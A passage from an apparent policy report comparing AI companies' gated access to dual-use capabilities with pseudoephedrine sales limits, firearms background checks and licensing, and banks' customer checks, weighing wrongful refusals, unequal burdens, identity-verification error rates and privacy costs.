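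The substitute for pseudoephedrine caused a less visible problem. To keep a decongestant on open shelves, manufacturers replaced pseudoephedrine in many products with phenylephrine, which can't be made into methamphetamine. After early doubts about whether phenylephrine worked, an advisory committee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the evidence in 2007. It concluded that the usual 10-milligram dose worked, but asked for more research. In September 2023 another FDA committee voted 16 to 0 that phenylephrine taken by mouth at that dose doesn't relieve congestion. In November 2024 the FDA proposed removing oral phenylephrine from the list of ingredients that companies may sell for this purpose without a prescription.

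Americans spent nearly $1.8 billion on oral products containing phenylephrine in 2022. Not all of that was wasted, because many of the products also contain a painkiller, and some buyers would never have chosen pseudoephedrine. But because a substitute was readily available, the restriction had seemed to place little burden on buyers. Customers who took a box off the shelf got no warning that the stronger drug was behind the counter. Under Anthropic's first plan for AI research, users of Fable 5 would similarly have received weakened answers without being told. A fallback makes a block less burdensome only if it works, and users have to know they have been given a substitute before they can look for something better.

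Oregon and Mississippi both stopped requiring prescriptions for pseudoephedrine on January 1, 2022. Mississippi's legislators voted for the change by 42 to 4 and 117 to 3 (Corder, 2021, *MS Legislature loosens access to pseudoephedrine*). By then illicit producers relied less on pseudoephedrine because they had cheaper alternatives. Both states went back to limiting how much a customer can buy. The limit is 9 grams a month in Oregon, according to the medicine industry's trade association (CHPA, 2021), and 7.2 grams in 30 days in Mississippi.

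### Limits as a third option

If harmful use takes a stronger product or a larger quantity than ordinary use does, a limit on strength or quantity can let most honest users buy what they need without anyone judging their intentions. Someone bleaching their hair doesn't need 35 percent hydrogen peroxide, so the shop can sell a weaker product to everyone and check the identity of only the few who want a stronger one. In the earlier calculation, this shrinks the group of honest people who have to pass a check.

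A shop can enforce a concentration limit by reading the strength on the bottle, but a monthly quantity limit requires records of each customer's purchases. The American law therefore required photo identification from every buyer, including those who wanted one box. Because purchases were counted by customer, people could defeat the limit by using false identities or recruiting others to buy for them.

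The closest AI equivalent to a quantity limit is a cap on how much an unverified user can use a dual-use capability. A company could let anyone scan a few thousand lines of code a day for flaws, but require verification to scan millions. A cap would suit harms that depend on scale, such as phishing, because fraudsters write to thousands of strangers while a small business writes to dozens of customers. It would do little about a single exploit for a widely used program, because a user could get the exploit in one answer.

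In biology, an honest user may even need more requests than someone building a weapon. The honest biologist in the earlier example made ten times as many, so any cap low enough to stop the weapon builder would also have stopped the biologist. A cap is also easier to evade online than at a pharmacy, because creating a new email address takes less effort than getting a false driving licence or recruiting someone with a real one. To enforce a cap, the company would have to link accounts to people, which would again require an identity check.

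For AI, the equivalent of a concentration limit is a limit on how strong or detailed an answer can be. A model might explain a software flaw and write the patch for anyone, but write a working exploit only for verified defenders. Similarly, Anthropic's fallback lets anyone put a virology question to an Opus model, while vetted scientists can use Mythos 5.2. Opening more accounts doesn't help an attacker, because they all get the same weaker model, but a patient attacker may still be able to combine many weak answers into something dangerous.

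A chemist can measure the concentration at which a solution becomes useful for a bomb, and that number doesn't change from year to year. An AI developer has to find the equivalent limit by testing each new model on both harmful and legitimate work. If the weaker model still gives attackers most of what they need, the limit offers little protection. If it is too weak for virologists' work, they will still need screened access to a stronger one, just as some people with blocked noses still need pseudoephedrine because phenylephrine doesn't help them.

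## Firearms licensing: checking the person

A shop can sell diluted hydrogen peroxide to anyone, but a rifle that can kill a deer can also kill a person, so gun laws rely mainly on screening users. In most of the United States, a licensed dealer checks the buyer's records at the time of sale. Britain and some American states make people get a licence first. Australia also requires a licence, and since 1996 it has banned some types of gun for nearly everyone.

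### An instant check, a licence or a ban

American gun dealers check buyers through the National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS), which the FBI has run since 1998. The buyer shows identification and fills in a form, but is not asked why they want the gun. The dealer then contacts the FBI or a state agency. The FBI's *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) Denials Report* (2024) describes a search of three national databases by the buyer's name and description. An examiner reviews any match and denies the sale if the record disqualifies the buyer, as a felony conviction would.

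More than 90 percent of these checks produce an answer within minutes, according to Giffords, a group that campaigns for gun control. Federal law doesn't require private sellers to run them, but 22 states have extended the requirement to some or all private sales. *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies* cites surveys suggesting that 28 to 43 percent of guns come from someone other than a licensed dealer.

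In states with a permit-to-purchase law, the buyer applies to the police or another authority before going to the shop. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) explains that applicants generally have to appear in person and that officials search both state and federal records. Massachusetts gives officials 40 days to decide, Connecticut 90 days for a handgun, and New York 180.

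British police go further, checking an applicant's criminal record and medical history, contacting referees, and usually visiting the home to see where the guns will be kept. Someone who wants a rifle must give a good reason for owning it, while the test for a shotgun is looser. The process often takes months, and the certificate lasts five years.

A licence can become outdated. In 28 American states, certain permits let their holders skip the federal check for up to five years, so a holder who commits a serious crime in that time may still be able to buy guns if the state is slow to revoke the permit. For this reason, Illinois requires its police to monitor the relevant databases continuously.

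After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in April 1996, Australia's federal and state governments agreed to ban the guns they considered most dangerous: semi-automatic rifles and both semi-automatic and pump-action shotguns. They made narrow exceptions for people such as professional shooters. A compulsory buyback then collected about 650,000 guns in a year. For other guns, the agreement required a licence, a genuine reason for ownership and a 28-day wait.

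### Wrongful denials

The FBI and state agencies received about 16.7 million applications in 2019 and denied 1.5 percent of them, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Background Checks for Firearm Transfers, 2019–2020* (2023). The FBI alone denied 116,587 sales in 2023. According to Giffords, it denied about 100,000 in 2025, nearly half of them because of a felony conviction.

People who think the FBI denied them by mistake can challenge the decision. In 2023 the FBI received 22,615 challenges and overturned 6,263 denials, or 28 percent of those challenged. In 2024, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Firearm Due Process Protection Act of 2025* (2025), it received 23,613 challenges and overturned 5,492 denials, or 23 percent. It upheld 13,021 and left 3,001 unresolved, and most of the rest had an invalid transaction number.

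The most common reason the FBI reversed a denial in 2023, at 27 percent, was that fingerprints showed the buyer wasn't the person in the record. In another 22 percent of reversals, a state's record was incomplete, showing an arrest, for instance, but not that the court had dismissed the case. The FBI also overturned 364 denials because of expunged records and 200 because of pardons. It attributed only 525 reversals to an incorrect decision in its own check, so most of the errors came from the records or from matching buyers to the wrong record.

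The reversals in 2023 amounted to about 5 percent of that year's denials, but the share of denials that were wrong is probably higher, because most people who are turned down never challenge the decision. Some know that they are ineligible, but others may lack the paperwork, distrust the FBI or buy from a private seller instead. If all denials were wrong as often as the challenged ones were found to be, the FBI would have made about 32,000 mistakes in 2023, compared with about 6,000 reversals. The true number is probably in between, because people who know they are eligible have more reason to challenge a denial.

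The FBI sends its denials to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which referred 9,009 cases to its field offices in 2023. ATF decided that 231 of the people involved, or 2.6 percent, weren't prohibited from having a gun. But it chose which cases to refer under its own guidelines, so the referred cases aren't a random sample of denials.

Even a perfect audit of the records would measure only mistakes in applying the law. A man with a 30-year-old conviction for cheque fraud may be no danger to anyone, yet the FBI would count his denial as correct.

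Members of Congress disagree about how well the appeals work. The committee's Republican majority says that nothing forces the FBI to meet its 60-day deadline, and that applicants may have to start again because the FBI deletes appeal files after 90 days. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat, says the FBI told his staff it had answered every challenge within 60 days. The committee's bill would require a court hearing within 30 days of a lawsuit and make the government prove that the buyer was ineligible. Raskin doubts there is a problem to solve but doesn't oppose the bill.

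### Checks that run out of time

If the FBI hasn't given a final answer after three business days, federal law usually allows the dealer to complete the sale. About 4 percent of checks take longer than that. The FBI keeps working on them but destroys any that are still unresolved on day 88, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). Roll Call (2019) found that the FBI never completed almost 73 percent of the late checks from 2018. For 2024, the share without a final result was almost 71 percent, according to Giffords.

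The FBI's late background checks identify many people who shouldn't have been able to buy a gun. The FBI told ATF of 3,139 denials in 2023, and at least 2,232 in 2025, in which the buyer might already have the gun. ATF then has to get the gun back. In one set of 2,519 such sales, the FBI took an average of 25 business days to find that it should have refused the buyer.

These retrieval cases greatly understate the number of false negatives. Everytown Research, which also supports stricter gun laws, calculated that from 2015 to 2019 the FBI resolved about 77,000 late checks a year, and 5.3 percent of them turned out to be illegal sales. The FBI denied only 1.3 percent of the buyers whose checks it resolved immediately. If 73 percent of late checks were never finished, about 207,000 a year went unresolved. At the same 5.3 percent rate, these would include another 11,000 illegal sales. This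 estimate is rough because nobody knows how many dealers went ahead with the sale or whether the unfinished checks resembled the finished ones.

In the best-known failure, in 2015, a man with a disqualifying history of drug use bought a pistol after his background check had gone three business days without an answer. About two months later he murdered nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. Gun-control groups call the time limit a loophole. The Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* records the objection that the limit's effects are intended. The limit prevents officials from blocking a lawful purchase indefinitely by doing nothing.

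Some states have stricter rules. Delaware makes dealers wait up to 25 days for an answer, and Colorado, Florida, Oregon and Utah make them wait until the check clears. Walmart's own policy is also to wait until the check clears. AI developers' verification programmes also refuse access by default, so a slow review delays the applicant but doesn't let an impostor in.

A check also depends on its databases. Edwards (2026), in *Hackers Target FBI Database Used to Vet Gun Buyers*, reported that a hack of an FBI database halted gun background checks in Washington State in November 2026. An AI company that relied on a single identity service would face the same choice during an outage, between admitting new users unchecked and shutting them all out.

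Prohibited buyers who try to purchase a gun face little risk of prosecution. Of the 9,009 cases that ATF referred to its field offices in 2023, 14 had led to an indictment by the end of the year and five to a conviction. The FBI also cannot easily study the most important false negatives, the people it approved who later became violent, because it must purge the records of approved sales within 24 hours. The purge protects gun owners' privacy.

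### What happened in Connecticut and Missouri

The main evidence for licensing comes from two states that changed their laws in opposite directions. Connecticut began requiring a permit to buy a handgun in 1995, and Missouri abolished its permit requirement in 2007. Researchers compared each state with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other states, which is the same method used to study Mississippi's cold-medicine law. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* (Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022) reviews these studies and most others that use the method.

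| Estimated change | Earlier study | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, gun homicides | −40% | −28% |
| Connecticut, gun suicides | −15% | −33% |
| Missouri after repeal, gun homicides | about +25% | +47% |
| Missouri after repeal, gun suicides | +16% | +24% |

The earlier estimate for Missouri's homicides comes from a 2014 study by Daniel Webster and colleagues, which used a different method and fewer years of data. The later estimates in the table all come from one 2020 study. Every estimate is in the direction we would expect if permits save lives, but some changed a great deal as researchers added years of data and revised their methods.

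Webster (2022), who also worked on the later study, points out that Connecticut had the largest fall in gun homicides when it and 32 comparison states were each measured against their own synthetic versions. If the law had no effect and all 33 states were equally likely to rank first, Connecticut would have had about a 3 percent chance of doing so.

That is fairly strong evidence that something unusual happened in Connecticut, but it doesn't prove the permit law was the cause. The method assumes a state adopted no other gun policy during the period. But Connecticut began seizing guns from people it considered dangerous in 1999, and Missouri lowered the minimum age for carrying a concealed gun in 2011 and again in 2014. The first synthetic Connecticut also consisted mostly of Rhode Island, a small state where a few extra killings noticeably change the homicide rate.

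The synthetic state can also match the real one poorly before a law changes. *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws*, a study of suicides among young people, found that suicides without guns among young adults had already risen above the synthetic state's level in 2006, a year before Missouri repealed its permit law. The repeal can't explain that earlier rise, so other influences on suicide in Missouri may have been changing too.

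Degli Esposti and colleagues find the evidence on permits compelling but note that it comes from just these two states. A small group of researchers also produced much of the wider literature, and one person co-wrote seven of the 17 studies they reviewed. That may reflect the group's expertise, but it means fewer independent teams have tested the method's assumptions.

Siegel's broader study uses data from 48 states between 1976 and 2022 and compares changes within each state after a new law with changes elsewhere. Laws requiring a permit for every gun were associated with an 18.3 percent fall in gun homicides. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 1.9 percent fall to a 32 percent fall, so the effect could be very small. Homicides without guns did not change significantly, which is reassuring because a general fall in violence would probably have reduced those too. But states with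 permit laws already had fewer gun homicides, and in half of them the trend just before the law differed moderately from the trend elsewhere.

### Why a licence may do more than a check at the sale

In the same study, requiring a check for every sale but no permit was associated with no significant change in gun homicides. The estimate was a rise of 3.7 percent, with an interval from a 5.3 percent fall to a 13.6 percent rise. In 1991 California extended background checks to private sales and barred people convicted of certain violent misdemeanours from having guns. Researchers compared California with a synthetic version drawn from 32 states and found no significant change in gun homicides or suicides through 2000.

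Siegel suggests that facing a police officer may deter some people from applying for a permit, and that state databases are better than federal ones at revealing lesser offences, such as stalking. Having more time probably helps too, since an official with 30 days can telephone a court that doesn't reply within three. Experience with buyers under 21 supports this. Since 2022 the FBI has had to contact state and local agencies about these buyers, and it can take up to ten business days if it finds something to investigate. The Boerne Star describes a denial in December 2023 that depended on a state police officer's records of the buyer's drug use, which NICS didn't have.

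Noncompliance is another likely reason. A private seller who skips a check may never get caught. When Washington State extended checks to private sales, opponents held an "I will not comply" rally at the capitol. In Colorado, many county law enforcement officials said they wouldn't enforce their state's law. The number of checks didn't measurably rise in either state. Incomplete records may also help explain California's result. *Effects of comprehensive background-check policies on firearm fatalities in 4 states* notes that record keeping was far less complete in the 1990s.

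Permits may work partly because the forms, fees, trips and waiting discourage many people from buying a gun, including harmless ones. The fall in Connecticut's gun suicides fits this explanation, since most people thinking of suicide have no disqualifying record. In the earlier calculation, part of the benefit of such a licence would come from a high checking cost, c, rather than from a low pass rate for dangerous applicants, m. An AI company that copied the paperwork might drive away honest users without stopping a determined attacker.

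Reviewers have rated the evidence differently. The research organisation RAND (2026) based the final planned edition of its review on 207 studies and reported increased confidence that permit laws "may reduce total and firearm homicides". County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws* goes further, finding strong evidence that licensing reduces gun homicides and gun suicides. The Trace (2024) reported that RAND had also found limited evidence that licensing may reduce mass shootings.

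RAND is more favourable than Siegel to checks on private sales. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) rates the evidence that these checks reduce total homicides as "moderate", its second-highest rating. The difference may be partly one of definition, since many older studies didn't separate checks at the point of sale from checks for a permit. The evidence for permits is better than the evidence for instant checks alone, but it isn't good enough to predict precisely how a new permit law would affect a state.

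### Australia's ban

Studies of the Australian ban disagree more than its reputation suggests. Degli Esposti and colleagues describe one that used data from 1967 to 2007 to compare Australia with a weighted average of other countries, chosen from 28. Homicides fell significantly after the buyback. As a check, the researchers also looked at road deaths, which gun laws shouldn't affect, and found no significant fall. Suicides didn't fall significantly either, perhaps because the ban covered only certain long guns.

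In 2010, Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill reached almost the opposite conclusion about suicide. They compared Australian states where the buyback collected more guns with those where it collected fewer, and estimated that the buyback cut gun suicides by almost 80 percent. Their estimate for gun homicides was similar in size but much less certain.

Simon Chapman and colleagues counted 13 mass shootings that each killed at least five people in the 18 years up to and including Port Arthur, and none from then until May 2016. They also found that gun deaths fell faster after 1996 than before. But suicides and homicides without guns fell even more, so they concluded they couldn't attribute the overall fall in gun deaths to the law.

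The long absence of mass shootings is the best argument for the ban, because a semi-automatic rifle lets one person kill many people quickly and most owners can manage with something else, as a hunter can with a bolt-action rifle. In terms of the earlier calculation, V was only the difference between the two guns, so withholding the semi-automatic gave up fairly little.

When a government bans some guns, the licensing system still controls who can own the rest. In December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney. One of them held a gun licence and legally owned six guns. The federal government announced another buyback within days.

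### Rules or judgement

The instant check applies fixed criteria to written records. A licensing officer can often consider information the rules don't mention, such as a neighbour's warning, but may also favour friends or mistrust strangers. American courts and legislatures have recently moved towards fixed criteria. A failure by British police shows how much can depend on one official's judgement.

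To get a licence to carry a concealed handgun for self-defence, New Yorkers used to have to show "proper cause", which state courts interpreted as a special need that set the applicant apart from the general public. Robert Nash cited a string of robberies in his neighbourhood and a safety course he had taken, but a licensing officer allowed him to carry a gun only for purposes such as hunting and target shooting. In June 2022 the Supreme Court struck down the rule by six votes to three in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*. The Court held that ordinary citizens have a right to carry handguns in public and that a gun law must fit the country's historical tradition of regulation.

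The majority in that decision said that states could still require background checks and training for a licence under "narrow, objective, and definite standards", though long waits or high fees might make even those requirements unconstitutional. In 2024, a federal appeals court upheld Maryland's licence for handgun buyers, although it requires fingerprints and training and can take 30 days to get.

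Several groups of New York public defenders sided with the gun owners in *Bruen*. They told the Court that almost everyone New York prosecuted for having a gun without a licence was Black or Hispanic. For their clients, a vague rule meant a poor chance of getting a licence and the risk of prison for having a gun without one.

North Carolina offers more direct evidence about who gets a permit. A 1919 law required anyone buying a handgun to get a permit from the county sheriff, who had to be satisfied of the buyer's "good moral character". In a 2021 law review article, Nicholas Gallo reported that the sheriff in Wake County, which includes Raleigh, rejected Black applicants at about three times the rate of white applicants. The legislature abolished the permits in 2023, overriding the governor's veto.

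That gap doesn't show how much the sheriff's judgement contributed, because some applicants had criminal records that would have disqualified them anywhere. If the police arrest Black residents more often for the same conduct, a check based only on records will reproduce the disparity. Fixed criteria do make such a pattern easier to trace, because one can see which rule excluded whom, while a denial for lack of "good moral character" could rest on almost any reason.

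In Britain the police made the opposite mistake when they returned a shotgun to Jake Davison, a 22-year-old in Plymouth. He had a shotgun certificate when he attacked two teenagers in a park in September 2020, and he went through a scheme for low-level offenders instead of the courts. The police took away his gun and certificate that December but gave them back in July 2021. About five weeks later he shot and killed five people, including his mother and a three-year-old girl, and then himself. In 2023 an inquest jury found a catastrophic failure in the management of the force's licensing unit and criticised its staff's lack of training.

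An American-style instant record check would probably have approved Davison, because he had no conviction for the assault. Only an official who could consider conduct outside the court record could have stopped him. The police had the right information and the power to act on it, and they did so for seven months. They then wrongly decided that he had become safe, a judgement their staff had little training to make.

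These cases support using fixed criteria for ordinary refusals and allowing discretion only for specific warning signs, which the official must write down. British applicants can appeal to a court if the police refuse them, which gives officials a reason to keep good records. Decisions to restore access need at least as much scrutiny as first approvals. Anthropic and OpenAI both use some fixed criteria for their verification tiers but keep broad discretion over whom to admit or remove, and their applicants have far weaker rights of appeal.

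### Where guns differ from AI models

The Second Amendment limits what American governments may demand of gun buyers, but it doesn't bind a private company choosing its customers. The government must justify refusing someone a gun, and the three-day rule lets a sale proceed if it can't decide in time. Anthropic, by contrast, can leave an application pending for months. It can therefore accept far more false positives than a gun-licensing authority, and it is under less pressure to count them.

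Once a gun leaves the shop, the dealer has no control over it, and an agent may have to go to the buyer's home to get it back. An AI company that runs the model on its own servers can see each request and end a user's access in seconds. However, it can't take back an answer. Unlike a gun, a working exploit can be copied, and a user can send it to a thousand people before anyone closes the account.

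Criminal records are the part of gun licensing that is hardest to apply to AI. Gun checks rely on courts and police having recorded earlier violence, and people who have been violent before are more likely to be violent again. Almost nobody has been convicted of using an AI model to design a virus, and the person most able to do it may have a clean record. An AI company can check for past fraud or computer crime, but those records do little to predict who would attempt a biological attack.

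Researchers can also count thousands of gun homicides in the United States every year. Yet it took 22 years of data from Connecticut to produce an estimate that other researchers can reasonably dispute. Serious AI misuse in biology is so rare that a similar study would have almost no cases to count.

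## Who is wrongly shut out, and what recourse they have

If the FBI turns down a gun buyer, the buyer can learn the reason, challenge the decision and go to court. People turned down by an AI company have far fewer options. Who is turned down depends on whether the company withholds a capability from everyone or screens who may use it.

### How each policy spreads the cost

In the earlier worked example, a classifier flags about 100,000 honest users, each of whom would gain $1,000 a year from the capability. Withholding it from all of them causes a total loss of $100 million a year. Gating denies it to only 10,000 of them, which reduces the loss to $10 million a year.

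Both policies hurt some users more than others. Withholding a capability hurts specialists most, as it did virologists when Anthropic blocked biology requests. Screening restores access for specialists who have the required credentials but still shuts out those who don't.

An average pass rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that 90,000 of the flagged honest users work for established institutions and 10,000 work alone, and that the check passes 95 percent of the first group and 45 percent of the second. It still passes 90 percent overall, so the earlier calculation would give the same result. But the people who work alone, a tenth of the flagged honest users, now make up 55 percent of those wrongly refused.

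### Documents and faces

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask individual applicants for a government ID. About 800 million people have none, according to the World Bank presentation *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone* (Eichholtzer, 2026). Many are presumably children, because 95 percent of adults in low- and middle-income countries have ID, according to *Major financial inclusion progress made since 2011, World Bank says* (Biometric Update). In eight African countries, including Uganda, Tanzania and Mozambique, fewer than 70 percent of adults do, mostly because getting an ID costs too much or means travelling too far. *Why women lack ID* (Women's World Banking, 2026) reports that women are more likely than men to lack ID.

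Few of these people are penetration testers, so the requirement probably excludes few applicants today. It would exclude many more if AI companies began asking for ID before answering ordinary medical questions. A company that accepted only government digital IDs, which prove identity online, would exclude even more. Eichholtzer estimates that 1.8 billion adults lack access to one.

People who have an ID can still fail the check. In a typical remote check, the applicant photographs the document and takes a selfie. Software then decides whether the document is genuine, whether the faces match and whether the selfie shows a live person. The US General Services Administration tested this whole process by having 3,991 volunteers try five commercial products on their own phones. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues,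 2024) reports that four of the products wrongly rejected between 10.5 and 15.8 percent of people, and the fifth rejected 53.1 percent. Biometrics researchers call this error a false negative, but this report uses the term false positive.

One product rejected more than 21 percent of Black participants and more than 21 percent of participants with the darkest skin, compared with 15.8 percent of all participants. Another rejected unusually few Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders. Two showed no clear differences between groups, but the study could detect only large ones. For one of those two, a group's rejection rate had to differ from the average by almost eight percentage points for the study to detect it.

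A real applicant might do better or worse than these figures suggest. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they had passed, so those who failed couldn't try again, though real applicants often can. But the results leave out people who gave up partway through, who may have had more trouble than the rest. The vendors are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether Persona, which checks IDs for OpenAI, was among them.

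Even the best of these results would matter a great deal to a developer. In the worked example, 90 percent of honest users pass the entire check. If 10.5 percent failed the identity step, that alone would exceed the 10 percent allowed for wrongful refusals, before anyone checked credentials. If the result of a second attempt were independent of the first, only about 1 percent would fail both. But in practice, someone with a poor camera or an unfamiliar ID is likely to fail twice.

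Checking the document seems to be harder than matching the face. The US Department of Homeland Security tested seven document checkers in 2025. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that four rejected too many genuine IDs to meet the department's minimum standard. One rejected over 97 percent of genuine documents and accepted more than 10 percent of fakes. Another rejected only 0.6 percent of genuine documents but accepted 13.8 percent of fakes. All the genuine IDs came from Maryland and California, so the results are weak evidence of how the software would treat a card issued in Togo.

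In the same programme, 10 of 16 face-matching systems met every minimum standard, but three failed to match more than half of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. A company can therefore avoid most of these errors by choosing its supplier carefully.

How much wrongful rejections differ between groups depends partly on the photograph. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 face-recognition algorithms in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, though many have since been replaced. Wrongful rejection rates usually differed between groups by well under a factor of three. With lower-quality photographs from border crossings, the rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and that a badly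 angled camera can cause errors for very tall or short people. A selfie taken in a dim room on a cheap phone has the same problems.

Rates of wrongful matches, which let an impostor pass as someone else, varied much more between groups, by factors of 10 to over 100. People in the groups with high rates are easier to impersonate and might find that an attacker has already used their name to get access.

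### Countries, certificates and employers

Some people can't apply because of where they live. OpenAI says it can't approve accounts for Daybreak outside supported regions. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China or Russia, and since September 2025 it has also refused companies anywhere whose majority owners are based in such countries.

There is a security argument for excluding users in China. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required technology companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, so state hackers might learn of a flaw before its maker has fixed it. But location is a poor guide to intent, as is nationality, the criterion in the order of June 2026. A rule based on location also shuts out researchers in China who would report flaws in software used worldwide.

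Other requirements favour people with money or colleagues. Anthropic's tier for writing exploits isn't open to individuals, including self-employed testers. A firm with neither accreditation nor recent credit for finding a flaw needs two certified testers, which rules out a one-person firm. One of the certificates Anthropic accepts, the OSCP, cost about $1,750 with its course in 2025, more than Uganda's annual economic output per person.

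OpenAI refuses applicants under 18 and requires individuals to have a paid plan as well as the security key. Santiago Lopez, a self-taught Argentinian, earned his first reward for reporting a software flaw at 16. In 2019, when he was 19, he became the first person to earn $1 million through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. At 16, he would have been too young to meet OpenAI's age requirement. His case shows that age limits for powerful hacking tools, though easy to justify, exclude some unusually good defenders.

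In biology, OpenAI admits only institutions, so people are shut out mainly because they don't work for one. Feldman and colleagues argue that people without an institution have little need for the most dangerous design tools, since they would need a laboratory to test the results. That is true of most people, but a computational biologist without a laboratory can do useful work by analysing designs that others test. Their proposal lets an institution sponsor an outsider if it takes responsibility for that person's conduct.

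Feldman and colleagues also suggest treating an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk. This seems unfair, because a university may refuse simply to avoid liability for a stranger. Carter takes more account of such cases in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which NTI published in January. Carter makes equitable access one of the framework's two central principles and asks platforms to apply transparent criteria consistently. Wybitul suggests manual approval for researchers in countries where the usual certificates don't exist. That would help if the company had staff who could judge unfamiliar evidence.

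### What banks' customer checks have cost

Feldman and colleagues argue that society can live with identity checks on a huge scale, because banks verify every customer and payments still go through. This matches most customers' experience, but the checks heavily burden a minority, in three ways that AI companies could easily reproduce.

The first is the false alert. Automated systems compare transactions with supposed patterns of crime and raise an alert when they match, according to Swift, the network that banks use to send each other payment messages. A common estimate, repeated by Retail Banker International, is that 95 percent of these alerts are false. A 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, is broadly consistent with that estimate. Nineteen American banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and reported about 640,000 cases to the authorities, or one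 for every 25 alerts. The comparison is rough because one report can cover several alerts.

The 95 percent is a share of alerts, not of customers. Staff dismiss most alerts without the customer knowing, and human reviewers could likewise dismiss mistaken flags on AI conversations before they affect users.

Mistaken identity does more damage. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California, and the dealer ran a credit check. TransUnion, the credit bureau that supplied the report, warned that his name matched one on the US Treasury's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people Americans may not do business with. The salesman refused to sell to him, and his wife bought the car instead. TransUnion had compared only first and last names, without checking dates of birth.

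Over seven months, 8,185 people had a misleading alert of this kind in their files. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to a business could sue for damages over the inaccurate files. The majority held that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm.

Feldman and colleagues want providers of biological AI to check users against the same Treasury list. A company that has seen an applicant's passport could avoid most of TransUnion's errors by comparing dates of birth. Their proposal for a shared register of users who have lost access carries a greater risk. It would stop a banned user from moving to another provider, but one provider's mistake would also shut an innocent person out of all the others. Ramirez had a legal right to inspect and dispute his file, which a user on the register might not have.

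The third harm arises when a bank avoids a whole category of customer, a practice called de-risking. In 2013 Barclays told about 250 money-transfer firms that it would close their accounts. One of them, Dahabshiil, which many Somalis in Britain used to send money to their families, won a temporary court order to keep its account open. In 2015 a California bank that handled most of the money sent from the US to Somalia closed the accounts of Somali transfer firms. In a 2017 survey commissioned by the Charity & Security Network, two-thirds of American non-profits working abroad reported trouble with their banks, most often delayed transfers or higher fees. Only 6 percent had lost an account, but a delayed transfer can hold up food or medicine.

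Banks behave this way because a small charity's account earns them little, while a regulator can fine them heavily if the charity's money reaches a terrorist group. Nobody fines them for turning away an honest charity. An AI company also earns little from an independent researcher's subscription and would face terrible publicity if that researcher misused the model, so it is likely to refuse too many unfamiliar applicants, even if its written criteria are fair.

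### The cost to privacy

People who pass a check also give up some privacy. When a verified biologist asks which mutations help a virus escape antibodies, the company can link the question to their passport. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme waives data retention only for organisations that already had an exemption, so an independent researcher who values confidentiality can't get the same terms as a large company.

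Stored identity documents can also leak. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, disclosed that hackers had broken into a supplier's system and might have taken the ID photographs of about 70,000 users. Many had sent the photographs to appeal a decision about their age. Appeals help people whom an automated check has refused, but they often create another sensitive record.

Some people will avoid lawful questions if they think someone is keeping a record. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, compared page views for 48 Wikipedia articles on topics related to terrorism before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures revealed how widely the NSA monitored the internet. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent, depending on the measure, though part of the fall may have come from declining public interest in terrorism. Those readers didn't have to show ID, and a passport check could easily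 put off more people.

Screening would probably most deter people whose questions could get them into trouble with whoever vouches for them. A technician who suspects that their laboratory is handling a virus unsafely might want to ask an AI model about it, but may decide not to if access depends on the laboratory's approval.

US courts have recently accepted identity checks for some lawful material. A Texas law requires websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3. The majority agreed that adults have a right to see the material but considered the burden of proving their age incidental, because the state may keep the material from children. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, warned that many adults would stay away rather than reveal their identity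 to these sites, and would have required the state to meet a stricter test.

A law requiring identification for questions about virology would be harder to defend on this basis. It would aim to stop a few adults from misusing information that most people may lawfully read, rather than to protect children from it. Proving one's age also reveals much less than proving one's name, employer and project. The Texas law forbids anyone who checks a visitor's age from keeping the identifying information, whereas AI companies keep records to investigate misuse. Like the encryption cases, *Paxton* concerns only what the government may require.

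Several techniques could reduce the loss of privacy. For example, a university could issue a researcher a digitally signed certificate confirming that she has completed biosafety training. Her phone could then prove to an AI company that it holds a valid certificate without revealing her name. Eichholtzer recommends digital wallets of this kind partly because users share only what a transaction requires. She also warns that wallets requiring an expensive smartphone would exclude the poorest people, and suggests printed QR codes as an alternative.

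If users were fully anonymous, the company couldn't screen them by their conduct, because it couldn't tell which requests came from the same person. The certificate could instead give each user a fixed pseudonym for each service, so that the company could follow a user's behaviour and stop banned users from returning under new accounts. The university could keep the real name and disclose it only under a court order. But a researcher could still lend the certificate to someone else, and a pseudonym would do little to hide the identity of someone whose questions describe the unpublished work of a five-person laboratory.

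Companies could also keep less data. In the General Services Administration's study, the vendors had to delete all participants' data within 24 hours. An AI company could follow the same rule for passport images and selfies, and keep only a name and a record that the check succeeded. For monitoring, Wybitul recommends tools such as Anthropic's Clio, which groups and summarises conversations so that staff can see patterns without reading individual chats. This works well for trends, but to find out whether one person is building a weapon, an investigator eventually has to read that person's messages.

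### Reasons, deadlines and appeals

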